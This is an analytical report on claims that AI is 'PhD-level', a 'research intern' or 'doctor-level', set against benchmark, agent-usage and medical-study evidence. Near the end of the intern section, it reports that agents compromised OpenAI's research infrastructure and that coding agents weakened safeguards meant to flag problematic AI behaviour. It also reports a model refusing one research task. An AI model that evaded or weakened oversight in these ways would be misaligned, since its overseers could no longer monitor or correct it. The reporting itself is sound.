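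| Test-taker | Questions | Score | Share known, by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | all 448 | 34% | 12% |
| Experts in the field | all 448 | 65% | 53% |
| OpenAI's recruited experts | Diamond | just under 70% | about 60% |
| o1 (2024) | Diamond | 77.3% | 70% |
| Experts, according to LabIndex | Diamond | 81.3% | 75% |

The 81.3% probably overstates the experts' accuracy, because a question that confused the people checking it was less likely to count as high quality. OpenAI's comparison has the advantage that its recruits answered the questions after the subset had been chosen. But the announcement doesn't include the number of recruits or how much time they had, so it is hard to know how reliable the seven-point lead is.

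The lead also came mostly from physics, where o1 scored 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't break down its experts' scores by subject, so they can't be compared directly with o1's in each one. Still, a chemist who read "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" would not have guessed that o1 got more than a third of the chemistry questions wrong.

GPQA does measure something that comes with specialist training, since the experts outscored the outsiders by 31 points. But the experts still missed about a third of the questions despite having doctorates, which mainly certify other things. GPQA supplies the questions and lists the correct answer among four options, whereas a doctoral student has to find a question worth asking, may discover after a year that it has no good answer, and then has to decide what to do next. The test also doesn't cover running an experiment,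 working out why the results look wrong or persuading sceptical examiners.

The research group Epoch AI lists the features that tests like GPQA share: they are text only, easy to grade and made up of short tasks, and human experts used to do better on them than AI models. Experts no longer have that advantage. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* records a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, or 189 of the 198 questions, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. The best model missed only nine, fewer than the number that may be faulty, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from small differences among the top scores.

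### The objections and the "specific tasks" reply

An early objection appeared in July 2024 in The Dartmouth (2024), the student newspaper at Murati's former college. The article argued that her phrase apparently meant a higher score on 448 multiple-choice questions. The writer added sarcastically that readers didn't need to know this, only to hear the phrase and be amazed. The article appeared before o1 and correctly anticipated which test OpenAI would use.

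The best-known critic is Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate. In an interview at the All-In Summit in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's launch, he said that competitors liked to call their systems "PhD intelligences" and added, "I think that's nonsense" (The Singju Post, 2025). Windows Central quotes him as saying that the systems had "some capabilities that are PhD-level", but that general intelligence would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level". According to Futurism, he also said that the systems lacked the reasoning of great scientists, who can spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another.

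Hassabis had a commercial reason to talk down a rival's product, although his first criticism applies equally to the models his own company sells.

Users had meanwhile found simpler failures. When GPT-5 came out, Sherwood News collected examples that included trouble with the spelling of "blueberry" and a list of US states containing the letter R that featured Indiana and Illinois. The Register asked for a map of the United States and got one on which Oregon had become "Onegon", as Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* recounts. Quartz added a wrong answer to the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, which a twelve-year-old should be able to solve. (The answer is 0.79.)

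These examples show that GPT-5 could fail at things that anyone with a doctorate finds trivial, which is enough to refute the idea of an all-round expert. They don't show how often it failed, because people rarely post screenshots of correct answers. A misspelling of Oregon in a drawing is also weak evidence that a system can't spell it in a sentence. OpenAI described GPT-5 as an efficient model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. Altman's label covered both models, but a question about "blueberry" looks easy, so the router may well have sent it to the weaker one.

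Defenders of the label can reply that it was only meant for specific tasks, so misspelling a state's name doesn't disprove it. This is a fair reading of Murati and of the o1 announcement, and Hassabis's concession is nearly the same. It fits Musk less well, since he limited the claim to academic questions but extended it to every subject. It doesn't fit Altman's claim, which covered "any topic".

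The narrow version is also weak because Murati didn't say which tasks she meant. A model will always have PhD-level ability at some task, so her forecast was almost impossible to get wrong. The o1 announcement was more useful to readers because it named the test.

### Physics and mathematics in 2026

All of this concerned models that newer ones have since surpassed. By late 2026 there was much better evidence about how well models did research-level work, at least in fields where answers can be checked.

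For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked theoretical physicists for the hardest problems they could devise that related to current research, had no published solution, and had answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess. The resulting 50 problems cover areas ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The team estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

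One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them, taking care where the numerical solution is difficult. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Two of the weaker AI systems copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the kind of mistake an expert would catch.

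The team tested five agents, meaning language models with tools for writing and running code. Each attempted the 50 problems once with web search and once without, and received no hints. The table shows how many problems each agent solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
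| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, did this at an average cost of about $2.33 per problem. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right each time. With web search, it failed only one problem, a puzzle that asked for the equation behind a given curve and involved some wordplay. No other model solved it either. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed three more problems, including two that it wrongly rejected as unsolvable.

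The exact numbers are uncertain, but the reasons for caution don't come close to explaining away the result. Each agent had a single run, and 49 out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The organizers invited people they knew, so the problems aren't a random sample of physics. Some contributors had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so answers could have leaked.

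"PhD-level" is a poor description of GPT-6 Astra's performance. Supervisors often give such exercises to graduate students who are just starting research, so in one sense the problems are below the level of a finished doctorate. But Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50. The label suggests a specialist's depth in one field, while GPT-6 Astra had that depth in nearly all the fields the problems covered. The label is also too coarse to separate the systems. By the standard OpenAI applied to o1 in 2024, all five would probably count as PhD-level, yet the worst solved 21 problems and the best solved 49.

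The gap between label and ability is even wider in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list several important open problems that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after starting from smooth conditions, which carried a million-dollar prize. In some cases the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

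A doctorate in mathematics requires an original result, but no examiner expects a student to settle a question that the best mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years. Someone who took "PhD-level" literally in late 2026 might give such a system a thesis-sized problem and never think of trying a famous one. This under-reliance could do a mathematician far more harm than a misspelled map did anyone. The famous proofs are best cases, since failed attempts rarely make the news. They show what these systems can do with the right problem and effort, but give little idea of how often the systems succeed.

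### Choosing the problem

Chandra and colleagues explain that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a research project, after a physicist has constructed a theory, asked the right questions of it and turned one of them into something that can be calculated. The team found current agents weaker at these earlier steps. In their experience, agents are not adept at finding a simpler but still interesting problem when the original proves too hard, as a good researcher would. When the team asked agents for new problems, the agents tended to fixate on details that a physicist might find dull. The team had no measurements to support these impressions and acknowledged that other researchers might have had different experiences. They also said that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

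*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures something similar by comparing the research ideas and citations that language models choose with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 reached 22% of the human level at matching citations and 26% at matching ideas. Models from 2026 reached 28% on citations but only 14% on ideas. No group of models produced ideas as varied as the human ones.

A low matching score doesn't prove bad taste, because a model could in principle pick better ideas than people do and score lower as a result, but the lack of variety is harder to defend.

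Either way, the "PhD-level" label doesn't help anyone predict this pattern. An employer can assume that a person with a doctorate has some judgement about research as well as technical skill. A research group that assumed the same of the 2026 models might let them choose its topics, which is the use the evidence supports least, and keep the long calculations for its students.

### How quickly findings about AI models expire

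Critics' evidence can go out of date as fast as companies' claims. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, most of which described failures or biases, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and estimated how much of the effect remained at the end of September 2026, from 1 (as strong as in the original paper) to 0 (gone). They classed a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

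By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), writing for the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that a tendency to overthink simple arithmetic disappeared about six weeks after researchers described it, while one racial stereotype lasted more than three years.

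Queen and Zou give the example of invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made anything up, though some other models still did. Miscounting letters is another outdated example. The "blueberry" error was good evidence against Altman's claim in August 2025, but it is no longer a reason to doubt a leading model.

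Some weaknesses do not disappear within a year. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as bad arithmetic or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted better, and all three that grew stronger are of this kind: models favour their own writing when grading text, praise whatever the user already prefers, and choose "random" numbers unevenly. Several weaknesses that matter for safety, including susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), have weakened but remain. The verdicts also describe a trend across many models, so an "expired" failure can still be strong in the model someone is using.

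The same caution applies to claims of strength. In *IdeaTaste*, idea matching fell between the 2025 and 2026 models, which suggests that a skill measured in one generation won't necessarily carry over to the next. Readers can't check a label that omits the model name and date.

Academic publishing makes the problem worse, because many of the models tested are old by the time the findings appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the evaluation came out online. Of the publications from 2026, 68.7% tested models at least a year old.

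Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou's work, describes a case directly relevant to the "PhD-level" label. In April 2026, PLOS One published a paper reporting that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions in the life sciences. According to the methods section, the only AI tested was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not criticize the study's design, and the limitation is stated in the paper's discussion section. But anyone who read only the main finding would have gotten a comparison that was two years out of date and, in this case, made AI look worse than it was.

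## OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Unlike "PhD-level", OpenAI's next label came with a deadline. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information credited the forecast to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and called it "very specific", although "intern" could still mean many things.

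Early accounts differed accordingly. Pachocki said the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, told readers to expect an AI that could "autonomously handle entire research projects", but did not make clear whether this meant the intern or only the later researcher. By August 2026, OpenAI had demonstrated automated research that could do a junior AI researcher's work for a week, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story.

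On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal.

### The definition, one condition at a time

OpenAI's definition limits the intern to well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live objected in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, but a published definition at least lets outsiders compare the claim with the evidence.

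In a **well-defined task**, someone has already decided what to find out and roughly what an answer would look like. To see which parts of research its agents were doing, OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more text in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and the project's code thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

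Human direction could mean one instruction in the morning or a correction every ten minutes. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need direction too, so requiring it doesn't make the title "intern" wrong. But a manager would want to know how much of her day the direction takes, and she can't work that out from a count of tasks with "one or more" interventions.

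**"A few days"** refers to the time a skilled researcher would need, not to how long the system runs. It may describe about as much work as the junior researcher's week that OpenAI showed TIME. There is less evidence for tasks this long, because the intervention figure and the success rates that the press reported in November cover tasks of up to eight hours, a single working day.

### Use and competence

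By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. This figure attracted the most attention. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total.

The ratio of agent-workdays to human research days measures how much agents are used. Suppose a researcher starts four agents and leaves each running for six hours. They add 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, to the total, whether all four solve their problems or three reach a dead end. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure sounds close to a claim that research has become three times faster, which the data don't support. The figure could also understate the work done, because an agent may finish in twenty minutes something that takes a person all day.

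OpenAI's spending figures also measure use. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

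A decline in researchers' use of human help is better evidence of the agents' competence, though it is indirect. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken up the questions. Researchers who kept getting useless answers from agents would probably have gone back to their colleagues.

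The most direct evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, which OpenAI found generally rose between January and July across tasks of several lengths. Agents still needed significant steering, however, especially on complex work.

### The November follow-up

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This time, the success rates drew most of the attention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) give the main figures, which are in the table alongside those from September.

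| Figure | September report | November report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day | Use |
| Median daily use per researcher | over $600 | $2,400 | Use |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 | Use |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed intervention | over half | not among the reported figures | Competence |
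| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | not among the reported figures | 46% in October, 23% in March | Competence |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | not among the reported figures | 35% in October, 13% in March | Competence |
| Unaided success, monitoring training runs | not among the reported figures | 79% | Competence |
| Unaided success, inference and serving code | not among the reported figures | 25% | Competence |

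The last two rows cover 1 August to 18 October. Monitoring a training run means watching for problems while a new model learns. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

The 25% counts only unaided successes, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after one hint. The September finding gives a sense of how many successes the unaided rate leaves out. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed intervention, then the total success rate was more than double the unaided rate. Applied to March's 13%, that ratio would mean that over 26% of those tasks ended well. This is only a rough estimate because the two reports used different methods, but someone who gave up on agents because of the 13% would have lost a lot of useful help.

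For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and its chart of success over time omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report updated the method. In both reports, the time bands are estimates of human effort rather than timings of people doing the tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may tilt the sample towards work that is easy to check, where agents tend to do well.

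Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that their choices may have changed between March and October. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose agents succeed unaided on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and never improve at either. If *m* is the share of monitoring tasks:

- overall success = 79% × m + 25% × (1 − m)
- with m = 10%, overall success ≈ 30%
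- with m = 40%, overall success ≈ 47%

The overall rate has risen by half although the agents are no better. Researchers may simply have learned what agents were good at. The bias can also run the other way, because people who trust a tool more may give it harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues about OpenAI's agent tool Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. If OpenAI's own researchers also began giving agents harder work, the agents improved by more than the success rates suggest. Comparing tasks within a time band removes part of the problem, but two tasks that both take a person three hours can still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

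The rates also don't carry over to tasks nobody has delegated yet, because researchers gave the agents work they thought worth trying. A laboratory that delegates a different mix of tasks should expect different results.

### One success rate for two kinds of work

A hypothetical manager has 200 tasks to delegate, half of them monitoring and half serving code. She has heard that the system is like an intern and assumes that it will succeed unaided 52% of the time, whatever the task. Her guess matches the average of the system's success rates, which are 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. But her calibration gap is −27 percentage points on monitoring, where she trusts the system too little, and +27 on serving code, where she trusts it too much.

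She has time to review 100 of the 200 tasks. Suppose that a review always finds and fixes whatever is wrong. The agents will fall short on 21 monitoring tasks and 75 serving tasks, for a total of 96. Because she expects the same success rate on both, she reviews 50 of each and catches, on average, half of the problems, or 48. If she had known the separate rates, she could have reviewed all 100 serving tasks and caught 75.

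The best plan also depends on how much damage a mistake would do. An unnoticed fault in a training run might waste days of expensive computing, while bad serving code might fail harmlessly in a test. In that case she should keep some of her time for monitoring, but she needs the separate success rates to work that out. From experience with human interns, she would probably have known that watching a run is easier than writing serving code, though she could hardly have known that the gap was 54 points.

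### How the press rendered the title

TechRadar's headline about "menial tasks" understated the claim, while other outlets overstated it. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quoted the definition accurately, but the summary at the top described a system that completes multi-day tasks "independently" under human guidance. The article also reported the agents' running time as 3.1 workdays of work *produced*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* led with agents working more hours than the human researchers, which is correct as a count of running time, but readers could easily take it as a comparison of output.

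Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* correctly defined the intern beneath a headline about something much bigger. OpenAI does present the intern as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. But someone who read only that week's headlines could have thought that OpenAI had automated menial tasks, or that it was close to building a machine that improves itself.

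eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gave the most careful description, calling the system "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". This phrase is less memorable than "intern", but it makes clear that human researchers decide what needs doing and that several agents work at once. The article also explained that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

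Headlines became more specific when there were success rates to report. In November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents "stumble on core software engineering". This wording shows readers that performance is uneven, which "intern" conceals. It still overgeneralizes, because inference and serving code is only one kind of software engineering. According to the page's summary, agents also "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks, although OpenAI counted only successes without help.

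### Where the title overstates independence

People expect an office intern to find out who knows what, notice when two colleagues want incompatible things, and ask before building the wrong one. OpenAI's definition includes none of these skills, and AI systems score much lower on tests that include them.

*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that a team led by Xinping Lei published in November 2026. It placed 11 leading models in a simulated software company and gave them 101 assignments, each in a different code repository. Each assignment came with 26 simulated colleagues who held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the problem, but they fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.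 Full completion is a strict standard that a new human employee would sometimes miss too, but the gap is still wide. It comes from the untidy parts of a job that people take for granted when they hear a job title.

OpenAI's own staff had similar reservations. The Rundown AI reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about a flood of low-quality output, or "AI slop". They said that the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

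Anthropic has published a more direct measure of independence. It estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates, as The Rundown AI notes, but it specifies a degree of independence, which a job title doesn't.

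### Where it understates speed, scale and risk

An intern is one person, usually the least experienced on a team. OpenAI's researchers can start more agents at any time, and for more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. In a survey, the median of 101 respondents was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may be exaggerated, but probably no one would make that trade for a few interns.

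How much this activity speeds up research is uncertain. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that in OpenAI's November data, agent use and lines of code per contributor climbed steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 treats this as evidence against the judgment of METR, an outside evaluator, that AI help probably caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic. A shortage of computing power or a move towards fewer, better experiments could also explain the levelling off.

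The clearest evidence that "intern" can be too low a rank comes from another company's model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments, which most laboratories would leave to senior staff. It used eight new research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. For each task, a "Researcher", either a person or a model, decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results in every run, so the Researcher's programming skill could not decide the outcome. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for at most 40 hours.

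The human side was strong. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The main score is a ratio:

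- compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a given score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but even the low end is above the expert level. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was almost the same, at 2.25, when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven.

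Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, regardless of how much computing the models used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

Opus 5.5 is Anthropic's model, so its score can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim about its own system. TasteVal supplied the research problem and gave quick, easily checked feedback, so its tasks were well-defined in much the same sense as OpenAI's. This may be why the result differs so much from the complaints about research judgement at OpenAI, where a poor choice of direction might not show for months. But within such tasks, "intern" suggests the wrong division of labour. A manager would choose the experiments and give an intern the routine work, but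 on these eight tasks she would have done better to let the model choose the experiments.

The title also gives little idea of what can go wrong. According to OpenAI's September announcement, the company discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it further restricted where researchers could run Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

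Pachocki (2026) published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the day of the intern announcement. He writes that today's models can "carry out research projects", and recalls realizing in 2023 that people would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. He calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Kahn (2026) covered the essay and the announcement together for Fortune in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, with a headline that included Pachocki's hope that the industry would slow down. Readers who saw only the word "intern" would have had little reason to expect such a warning. A modest job title could matter even more where companies use job levels as safety thresholds.

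## Doctor-level claims and reliance on medical AI

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay titled "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?" Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, wrote it with three co-authors. They answered that autonomous AI quite possibly will, at least in some parts of medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect AI working without a doctor to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

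AI companies had long advertised that their models could pass doctors' exams. The essay went further, claiming that AI already beats practising doctors at parts of their job. The American Medical Association rejected the essay's conclusion within days.

### What the essay compared

Emanuel and his co-authors argue that language models outperform doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, selecting tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They based this argument on other teams' studies, most published since 2024, and ran no experiment of their own. Medical Economics describes four of the comparisons.

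| AI system and task | Cases | AI result | Doctors' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, interviewing patients | 159 simulated exams | 97% favourable ratings for eliciting complaints | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, diagnosis | 377 complex real cases | right diagnosis listed first in 60% | 15.9% (20 internists, 302 of the cases) |
| Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, diagnosis on a budget | 56 difficult cases | right about four times as often as the doctors, at 19.1% lower cost | worked without colleagues, textbooks or internet |
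| A voice-based AI, adjusting insulin | patients with type 2 diabetes | best dose reached in a median of 15 days | more than 56 days |

The insulin trial is the strongest evidence of the four because real patients received the treatment. It is also the narrowest, since a program can adjust insulin doses very well without being able to do anything else a doctor does.

The Microsoft comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage by denying them textbooks and colleagues. This shows what doctors can do unaided, but they can usually look things up when a patient has a baffling illness. Press coverage tended to omit such conditions. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, October 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims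 Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) compared the system with "Real Doctors", while the summary specified generalists and "controlled simulation conditions".

According to M3 Global Research, a Harvard team tested o1-preview, a 2024 model, on classic training cases and on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Across the tasks, the model included the right diagnosis or something close to it about 80% of the time and outperformed physicians. But someone had already questioned and examined the patients to produce those charts.

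The essay's more provocative claim is that a doctor who checks a superior AI system will usually make its results worse. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance below that of the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors suggest two possible causes, which are algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and deskilling, in which doctors lose abilities they no longer practise.

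They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. They also exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical work that robots can't do alone. Two of them have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In a separate opinion piece, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla disclosed an investment in a primary-care start-up. He called there only for a willingness to experiment with models "that put AI in control", which is easier to defend than a forecast that they will win.

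### The AMA's reply

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want to be "treated by an LLM", a large language model. He told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that he didn't think performing a diagnostic test was practising medicine. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* summarizes his view that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. The AMA's new framework on AI accordingly leaves human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology to physicians. The AMA also objects to calling AI a doctor in a press release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, and several states already forbid AI systems to use medical titles.

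The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since its members' work is at stake. Whyte's general point still matters, because a licensed doctor offers a lot that none of the five tasks includes, but it doesn't rebut the evidence on the tasks themselves. If an AI system diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, patients lose accuracy when the doctor makes the diagnosis, whatever else the doctor contributes.

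*American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Whyte also criticized the essay's evidence, objecting that some of the studies were simulations and that others contradicted the essay, including one from February 2026 in which most patients struggled to get useful expertise out of chatbots. Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes the first objection more precise in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that studies of AI mostly measure processes, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that better processes often fail to produce healthier patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

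The Kenyan trial can't settle the dispute, because its AI advised clinicians and never worked alone. Emanuel could cite it as another disappointing partnership between clinicians and AI. The trials Ranji demands, which would measure patients' health, would test both sides' claims, but according to the essay, current rules on liability, regulation and payment make such trials hard to run.

Regulators may soon have to decide what a doctor-level claim requires. Owens reports that in the same week, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. How useful that would be depends on which part of a physician's assessment the agency copies, since a written exam would add little to what companies already publish.

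### Licensing exams, from 2023 to 2026

GPT-4 answered 90% of US medical licensing questions correctly in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* also reports that it passed several medical licensing exams. Scores have since approached the maximum. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), four systems scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions.

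Jev 1.14, the system that got 99% on MedQA, scored lower on other tests in the same results: 93% on medical questions in Yoruba, 87% on a task about eligibility for clinical trials, and 82% on one about public-health claims. These are good scores, but nobody could have worked them out from the 99%. In all of these tests, someone had also written out the questions in full for the system, which patients rarely do.

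### The Oxford study

The February study Whyte had in mind was almost certainly a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford and published that month in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) call it the largest user study of language models for helping the public with medical decisions in their press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. They recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to match the demographics of UK adults.

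Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Each included details of the person's life and medical history, some of them irrelevant. A panel of physicians agreed unanimously on which conditions counted as correct answers and what the person should do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine. Everyone had to say what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance.

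The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Combining the figures in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* with those in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives this comparison:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
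| Control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. (VentureBeat wrote that the control group was "76% more likely" to name the condition. But 47.0% is only about 36% more than 34.5%, so the larger figure probably compares odds.)

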